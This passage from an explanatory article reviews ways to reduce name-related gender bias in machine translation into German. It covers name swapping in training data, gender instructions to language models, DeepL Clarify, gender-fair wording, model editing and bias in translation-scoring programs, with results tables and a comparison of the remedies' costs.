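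A website translating a CV fails these conditions if it guesses, because it could ask the user. Live subtitles are harder because there is no time to ask and little room for two forms, and a neutral rewording may not fit the sentence. If the only choices are "der Entwickler" and "die Entwicklerin", either one assigns Gloria a gender, and ignoring her name makes the wrong one more likely.

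## What reduces name bias, and at what cost?

A live subtitling system that has to print either "der Entwickler" or "die Entwicklerin" will make fewer mistakes about women if it gets better at inferring gender from names. Other systems can also ask the user, show two translations or use gender-neutral wording. Researchers and companies have tried all of these remedies, and most of them lower translation quality, make more work for the user or introduce new errors about other people in the text.

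### Swapping names during training

Wang and colleagues call their remedy SwitchEntity. It leaves the translation system alone and changes the sentence pairs from which the system learns:

1. Name-recognition software marks the names in each English sentence and in its German translation.
2. An alignment program works out which German word translates which English word.
3. Where a marked English name lines up with a marked German one, the two go on a list as a pair.
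4. The procedure sorts the people on the list into men and women by first name.
5. In each pass through the training data, it replaces every listed name with another drawn at random from the same group, in both languages at once.

One swap changes "Candidate Al Gore concedes the US election" to "Candidate JAY-Z concedes the US election" and replaces the name in the German translation too. The German uses the masculine noun "Kandidat", so inserting a woman's name would train the system to use a masculine noun for a woman. The names therefore have to be sorted by gender first.

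Every name in a group has the same chance of selection, so rare names appear about as often as common ones. Suppose a collection contains 10,000 mentions of women, using 2,000 different names, and "Adalynn" is in only one sentence. Without swapping, the system trains on that one sentence 20 times in 20 passes. With swapping, each name appears about five times per pass, so "Adalynn" appears about 100 times over the 20 passes, mostly in different sentences.

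| System | Women's names, before and after | Men's names, before and after | Remaining gap (points) | BLEU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, 5.9 million sentence pairs | 0.51 → 0.79 | 0.96 → 0.93 | 14 | 38.1 → 38.3 |
| German, 209,500 sentence pairs | 0.01 → 0.15 | 0.99 → 0.96 | 81 | 19.8 → 19.5 |
| French, small system | 0.02 → 0.16 | 1.00 → 0.97 | 81 | 25.4 → 25.5 |

The paper's abstract says the method "effectively eliminates the problem" with no effect on quality. Quality is indeed unaffected, as far as BLEU can measure it, but the problem is not eliminated. After treatment, the larger German system still gets 21% of women's names and 7% of men's wrong, and two of the three commercial systems of 2022 did better on women's names.

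Part of the remaining gap exists because the list of women includes some men, so even a perfect system would score only about 0.88. But these results are for full names, which this system handles better than first names. On women's first names it scored 0.26 before treatment, and Wang and colleagues don't report a score after treatment.

The sorting step can also introduce errors. If it classifies Jean Cocteau as a woman, the method may replace his name with Toni Morrison's in a sentence that calls him "der Schriftsteller" (the writer, masculine). Because the method teaches a system the usual gender of a name, it does not help with an Italian man called Andrea if the list gives Andrea as a woman's name.

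The evidence on tone comes from English-to-Chinese translation, where the gap between the most and least favoured celebrities fell from 0.40 to 0.21, or from 12 test sentences to about six. The remaining gap could arise by chance if names affected only five to ten of the 30 test words, so little consistent favouritism may remain.

SwitchEntity needs no new data, but it requires the original training data and a full training run, so a customer of a translation service cannot apply it. It may also suit large language models poorly, because they learn both facts and translation from the same text. Switching names in that text could teach them false facts, such as that JAY-Z conceded a US election.

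### Telling the system who is who

A user who knows the gender of the people in a text can supply it to the translation system. With an older system, the user puts a tag such as "FEMALE:" in front of the sentence. With a language model, the user can give an instruction in ordinary words. In *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods. They asked the model for a translation and told it which pronouns to use for each person, for example "she/her" for the developer and "he/him" for the engineer.

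They began with TED talk sentences whose translation depends on the speaker's gender. The table shows the share of gendered words with the right form.

| System | Source of the gender | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 (600 million parameters) | none | 53.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% |
| NLLB-200 | tag | 77.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| NLLB-200 | separate training for each gender | 86.9% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
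| GPT-3.5 | none | 54.0% | 56.7% | 51.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | instruction | 96.5% | 95.3% | 94.4% |

The scores cover only words that matched the masculine or feminine form in a human translation. For GPT-3.5 with the instruction, 64% to 77% of the words did. General quality scores also rose slightly. The study did not include German, and its models are several generations old, but there is no obvious reason why the task should be harder for a current model in German.

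Translations were less accurate for sentences about several people. When Lee and colleagues specified a gender for everyone in a sentence, GPT-3.5 used the right forms for at least 96% of the men but for only 78% of the women in Italian, 81% in French and 92% in Spanish. Accuracy was up to 24 points lower for sentences that mixed men and women than for sentences about one gender.

An instruction about one person can even damage the translation of another. Lee and colleagues showed this with WinoMT, the test in which each sentence has two people and a pronoun for one of them. They always assigned the other person the opposite gender. If "her" referred to the doctor, for instance, the instruction made the nurse a man. These are GPT-3.5's results in Spanish:

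| Content of the instruction | Right gender, person with the pronoun | Right gender, other person |
|---|---|---|
| no genders | 62.4% | 41.6% |
| gender of the other person only | 39.2% | 93.9% |
| gender of both people | 84.3% | 91.1% |

French and Italian showed the same pattern. If a translator tells the system only that Gloria is a woman, the system may therefore also use feminine forms for the man mentioned with her, even if the text calls him "he". Stating everyone's gender prevents most of these errors but takes more work.

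A training method intended to make NLLB-200 follow pronouns had the same side effect in an extreme form. In Spanish, it raised accuracy for the person the pronoun refers to from 72.0% to 91.2%. But the share of translations that gave the other person the opposite gender fell from 34.0% to 3.0%, so the method seems to have given almost everyone in a sentence the pronoun's gender. Most studies that use WinoMT score only the person the pronoun refers to, so they would have recorded a clear success. The method also lowered BLEU on Spanish translations of Wikipedia sentences from 44.3 to 39.8.

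Better instructions can help even without supplying a gender. *The power of Prompts* (Sant, Escolano and colleagues, 2024) tested many prompts on a small Llama 2 model and found one that raised its WinoMT scores by 12.4 points in Catalan and 11.7 in Spanish. But WinoMT sentences contain a pronoun, which a good prompt can help the model use. "Gloria is the developer of the company" has none, so a prompt would have to specify how to handle the name, and the paper did not test such prompts. It also cites an English-Italian study in which ChatGPT's translations stayed biased even when it was asked for alternatives.

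### What DeepL, Google and Microsoft offer for German

DeepL comes closest to asking the user, through a feature called Clarify that it announced in March 2025, according to The Star's *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context* (2025). Clarify looks for unclear passages and asks the user about them before settling the translation. The questions cover gender, idioms, numbers, dates and specialised terms, and the feature works between English and German, according to DeepL's product page *Clarify*, which was online in May 2026. At launch, only paying DeepL Pro users of the web translator could use it, according to heise online's *DeepL: New Clarify function asks about ambiguities*.

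DeepL gives no figures on how often Clarify detects an unclear gender. It also doesn't explain whether Clarify asks the user about the gender of someone with a name like "Gloria" or infers it from the name. If it infers it, Clarify is still guessing Gloria's gender, even though it asks about a person with a gender-neutral name like "Taylor".

Google Translate gives both a feminine and a masculine translation for some languages, in alphabetical order under the message "Translations are gender-specific", according to Google's help page as of June 2026. More languages have this feature for single words than for sentences, but the page does not list them. When the feature began in 2018, it covered single words translated from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and phrases and sentences translated from Turkish into English, according to Google Research's *Providing Gender-Specific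 Translations in Google Translate*.

By early 2024, Google offered both masculine and feminine translations into German, at least for single words. For *Sparks of Fairness*, Lardelli, Dill and colleagues (2024) entered English nouns for people into three translation services and recorded every translation offered. Google gave both "Siedler" and "Siedlerin" for "settler". It stopped offering a choice when the researchers typed "the" before the noun, so it probably didn't offer one for whole German sentences at the time. The table counts all the translations each service showed for the first 20 nouns in the singular.

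| Service | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral or inclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 32 | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| Microsoft Bing | 25 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepL | 49 | 17 | 3 | 7 |

Microsoft had a feature for showing both genders but did not seem to offer it for German, though that may have changed since. DeepL displayed the most alternatives, so the researchers tested it on all 115 of their nouns. About two thirds of its suggestions were masculine in both the singular and the plural. Feminine forms made up 18% of suggestions in the singular and 2% in the plural.

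Both approaches need someone present during translation, but a shop that automatically translates thousands of product reviews has nobody there to answer questions.

### Gender-fair German

A system could also avoid choosing a gender by writing "Entwickler*in" or rephrasing. In the 2024 tests, systems hardly ever did so unprompted. Lardelli and colleagues found in *Building Bridges* that, for single nouns in the singular, neutral and inclusive gender-fair forms each made up at most 2% of the eight systems' output. In whole passages, about 15% of DeepL's and GPT-3.5's translations were neutral and about 1% inclusive. Most of the neutral ones were words that German writers use anyway, such as "Reisende" (travellers) and "Befragte" (respondents), so they are not evidence of a preference for gender-fair language.

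These passages contained plural nouns, and a sentence about one named person is harder to translate neutrally. In the plural, "die Lehrenden" (the people teaching) covers everyone. *Lost in translation? Machine translation and gender-fair German* (Link, 2025) points out that in the singular a writer has to choose between the masculine "der Lehrende" and the feminine "die Lehrende". Only a noun like "Lehrkraft" (teacher) stays neutral, and many jobs have no such noun. DeepL's few inclusive suggestions in the singular were pairs with a slash, such as "der Sportler/die Sportlerin" (sportsperson), which leave out non-binary people.

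Limited acceptance is another drawback. Link writes that neutral nouns are widely accepted, but forms with an asterisk, colon or underscore are highly controversial. The Council for German Orthography does not treat these forms as a core part of German spelling. A newspaper or public authority may therefore be unable to print the one form that covers everybody.

Developers who wanted to train systems to write gender-fair German would need an inexpensive way to recognise it. Language models were poor at this in 2024. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each found three of the 26 neutral translations in Lardelli and colleagues' sample from the European Parliament. GPT-3.5 also wrongly labelled seven others as neutral, and GPT-4 one. Newer models may do much better. A prompt that asks for "Entwickler*in" may also work well, but the translation tests measured only what systems wrote without such a prompt.

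### Erasing stereotypes from a finished model

If the word "mechanic" pushes a translation towards the masculine, removing that push should let other clues influence it more. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) does this by editing a trained language model. But the model needs some information about gender. "King" should still lead to "he", and "die Ärztin" should still refer to a woman.

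They first collect the model's internal numbers for 219 jobs that carry a stereotype but no stated gender, using prompts such as "The [job] is there", after which the German translation has to begin with "Der" or "Die". They do the same for 13 pairs with a stated gender, such as "king" and "queen". Call the internal numbers *x*, the stereotype *b* and the stated gender *f*. The basic method looks for a transformation *P* that changes *x* as little as possible but removes its correlation with the stereotype:

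minimise the average of ‖*Px* − *x*‖², subject to Cov(*Px*, *b*) = 0

In real models, *b* and *f* affect overlapping parts of *x*, so this can also alter the information about stated gender. The method therefore leaves unchanged any direction in *x* that carries much more information about stated gender than about stereotypes, and a threshold sets how much more.

The edit only partly separates stereotypes from stated gender. In one Llama 2 model, it removed about 99% of the stereotype signal in each edited layer, but also 54% to 69% of the stated-gender signal. In an English test of whether the model continued with "he" or "she", stereotypes lost about half their influence and stated gender lost a little over a third. Without the step meant to spare stated gender, it lost about half.

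For translation, Limisiewicz and colleagues edited ALMA-R, a Llama 2 model with further training for translation. These are the results from English to German, with the two gaps measured on WinoMT:

| Version | Advantage for stereotypical jobs | Advantage for men | COMET (quality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 30.5 | 3.7 | 86.7 |
| Stereotypes erased, nothing spared | 20.5 | 10.0 | 85.3 |
| Dual Debiasing, low threshold | 22.6 | 3.3 | 85.1 |
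| Dual Debiasing, high threshold | 22.1 | −10.1 | 85.4 |

The edit removed about a quarter of the advantage for stereotypical jobs. (The paper also gives 14.4 instead of 22.6 for what looks like the same set-up, without explaining the difference.) It also lowered COMET, an automatic quality score, by more than one point. The high threshold is meant to preserve more of the stated gender, and the paper treats a lower value in the third column as better. But −10.1 means that the model now did ten points better with women than with men, a larger imbalance than the original. On a second test with sentences from real texts, the low threshold reduced men's advantage from 32.5 to 27.8 points.

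None of these sentences tests the effect of a name. Weakening stereotypes should make a mechanic called Gloria more likely to be translated as a woman, but the masculine default would remain. It is also unclear whether a name would count as a stereotype or as evidence of gender. "Gloria" suggests a woman, as "nurse" does, though more strongly, so an edit that weakens the association of "nurse" with women could do the same to "Gloria".

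### When the scoring program prefers the masculine

Quality estimation programs score a translation without comparing it with a human reference. Developers use them to discard poor sentence pairs before training and to pick the best of several translations afterwards. If a program scores masculine forms higher, either use can undo some of a remedy's effect on name bias.

*Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 such programs on pairs of human translations that differed only in gender. The English source did not specify the gender, so both versions deserved the same score. In eight languages, including German, most programs scored the masculine version higher. One source sentence gives only the surname of the Ukrainian politician Yulia Tymoshenko. The program xCOMET XL gave a higher score to an Italian translation that made her a male academic, even when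 it was also given a preceding sentence that showed her gender.

A filter can magnify these small differences in score because many translations score close to the cut-off. With one program and a typical cut-off of 0.8, 75% of the masculine Italian translations passed and 63% of the feminine ones. Iluz and colleagues, in *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* (2023), counted 9.6 masculine job nouns for every feminine one in German training text. A filter with the same pass rates would raise this ratio to 9.6 × 0.75 ÷ 0.63, or about 11.4 to 1. The effect in German is probably weaker, because a smaller version of that program scored feminine translations about 7% lower than masculine ones in Italian but only 1% lower in German, according to Jang and colleagues.

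In theory, choosing among finished translations could do more damage. Suppose a system writes "Entwicklerin" for Gloria 79% of the time and produces 50 candidates. At least one will almost certainly say "Entwickler". If the candidates differed in nothing else, a program that scored the masculine form even slightly higher would pick it every time and cancel the effect of the remedy.

Real candidate translations also differ in wording, which seems to matter more. Zaranis and colleagues had TowerInstruct produce 50 translations of each sentence in six languages, including German, and used a scoring program to choose among them. Without selection, the surplus of masculine over feminine forms was 45.7. It rose to 46.8 with CometKiwi 22 and fell to 43.5 with CometKiwi 23 XXL. The paper concludes that selection can amplify bias, but both changes are small, and there is better evidence that filtering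 does harm. CometKiwi 23 XXL reduced the surplus even though it had the stronger preference for masculine forms in the paired test, so that test is a poor guide to the effect of selection.

The programs did worse at using context. When only the preceding sentence stated the gender, the two versions of xCOMET made four to five times as many errors about women as about men. GPT-4o, used as a scorer, gave translations with the right and the wrong gender the same score in 38% of cases. This matters for users who supply a gender in an instruction. A scoring program normally receives only the sentence and its translation, so it cannot check whether the translation follows a request for "die Entwicklerin".

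### FairQE and GAMBIT+

Jang and colleagues designed FairQE to correct such scores. A language model first looks for gender cues in the English sentence and the translation. It then writes the missing feminine, masculine or neutral versions, and an ordinary scoring program rates all of them. Finally, the language model sees the versions and gives a score of its own. The final score is a mixture:

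final score = *w* × language model's score + (1 − *w*) × ordinary score, where *w* = *B* ÷ (1 + *B*)

For a gender-ambiguous sentence, *B* is five times the difference between the highest and lowest ordinary scores. Suppose the masculine version gets 0.84, the feminine 0.80 and the neutral 0.78. The difference is 0.06, so *B* is 0.3 and *w* is 0.3 ÷ 1.3, or 0.23. If the language model gives both the masculine and feminine versions 0.90, their final scores are 0.854 and 0.823, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.040 to 0.031.

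These are the German results. In the two middle columns, 1 means equal scores.

| Scoring method | Feminine ÷ masculine | Neutral ÷ gendered | Prefers the stated gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 0.994 | 0.974 | 99.2% |
| FairQE with CometKiwi 22 | 0.999 | 0.980 | 99.7% |
| MetricX 24 L | 0.991 | 0.992 | 97.6% |
| FairQE with MetricX 24 L | 0.995 | 0.992 | 98.2% |
| MetricX 24 XL | 0.999 | 0.988 | 98.5% |

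German showed little bias against feminine forms even without FairQE, and MetricX 24 XL alone comes about as close to parity as CometKiwi does with FairQE. CometKiwi penalises neutral wording more than feminine wording, and FairQE removes only about a quarter of that penalty. FairQE improved CometKiwi's overall agreement with human ratings of German translations from 0.743 to 0.812. A language model that only listed translation errors reached 0.830, but it was less fair to feminine forms.

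The method needs at least three requests to a language model for each translation with a gender cue, so choosing among 50 candidates for a single sentence would take 150 or more. The main experiments evaluate the scores but do not use them to select translations.

FairQE may not help Gloria either, because her name doesn't clearly fit any of its categories of gender cue. Unless the language model treats the name as a stated gender, FairQE will aim to give "Gloria ist der Entwickler" the same score as the feminine version.

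GAMBIT+ (2025), a test set with Icelandic among its 11 target languages, provides further evidence of bias in scoring programs. Each English text contains a job noun of unstated gender and has two translations that are supposed to differ only in gender. The GAMBIT+ paper reports that the programs show a clear overall tendency to favour the masculine version. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* objects that Icelandic has few such pairs, since 381 of the 394 job nouns in an earlier study were masculine.

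Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the translations and often invented a feminine form. For "professor", it used the same noun twice and preceded it with the Icelandic for "Sir" or "Mrs", titles that Icelanders rarely use. For "nuclear power plant operator", it made up a word and added "(fem.)" to one copy. A newer Claude model checked the pairs and passed 86.75% of the Icelandic ones, the lowest share of any language. The critics suspect that even this figure is too high.

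A scoring program should mark down an invented word, so the Icelandic results are weak evidence of bias. The critics looked at examples but did not count the bad pairs. Their objection is much weaker for languages that regularly form feminine job nouns, as German does with "-in".

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it needs | Whom it helps most | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwitchEntity | training data and a new training run | women with rare names | slightly more errors on men's names; no help for people whose gender is unusual for their name |
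| Stating each person's gender | someone who knows the people | anyone whose gender is known, whatever the name | work for the user; errors about people left out |
| Clarify, or two versions | a user who can answer or choose | the same people | time; no use in automatic translation |
| Gender-fair wording | a system that can write it and a publisher that accepts it | non-binary people and people of unknown gender | disputed spellings; neutral nouns hide women |
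| Dual Debiasing | access to the model's internal numbers | people in jobs that go against the stereotype | lower quality; weaker response to stated gender |
| FairQE | several language-model requests per translation | people whose feminine or neutral forms score too low | computing time; may ignore names |

Stating the gender is the most promising choice for a publisher. The instruction takes little effort to add, it had the largest measured effect, and it is the only remedy in the table that gives a man called Andrea the correct gender without anyone checking the result. A publisher that already keeps a list of approved names for its translations could add each person's pronouns, provided the pronouns come from the person or a reliable text and storing them is acceptable.

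A company that translates strangers' texts automatically has no such list. It can guess gender more accurately with a method like SwitchEntity or avoid guessing by using neutral wording, and it should check how its scoring program affects the results of either approach. A program that ignores names would not raise a system's score for having learned that Gloria is usually a woman, and one that penalises neutral nouns would tend to favour "Lehrer" over "Lehrkraft".
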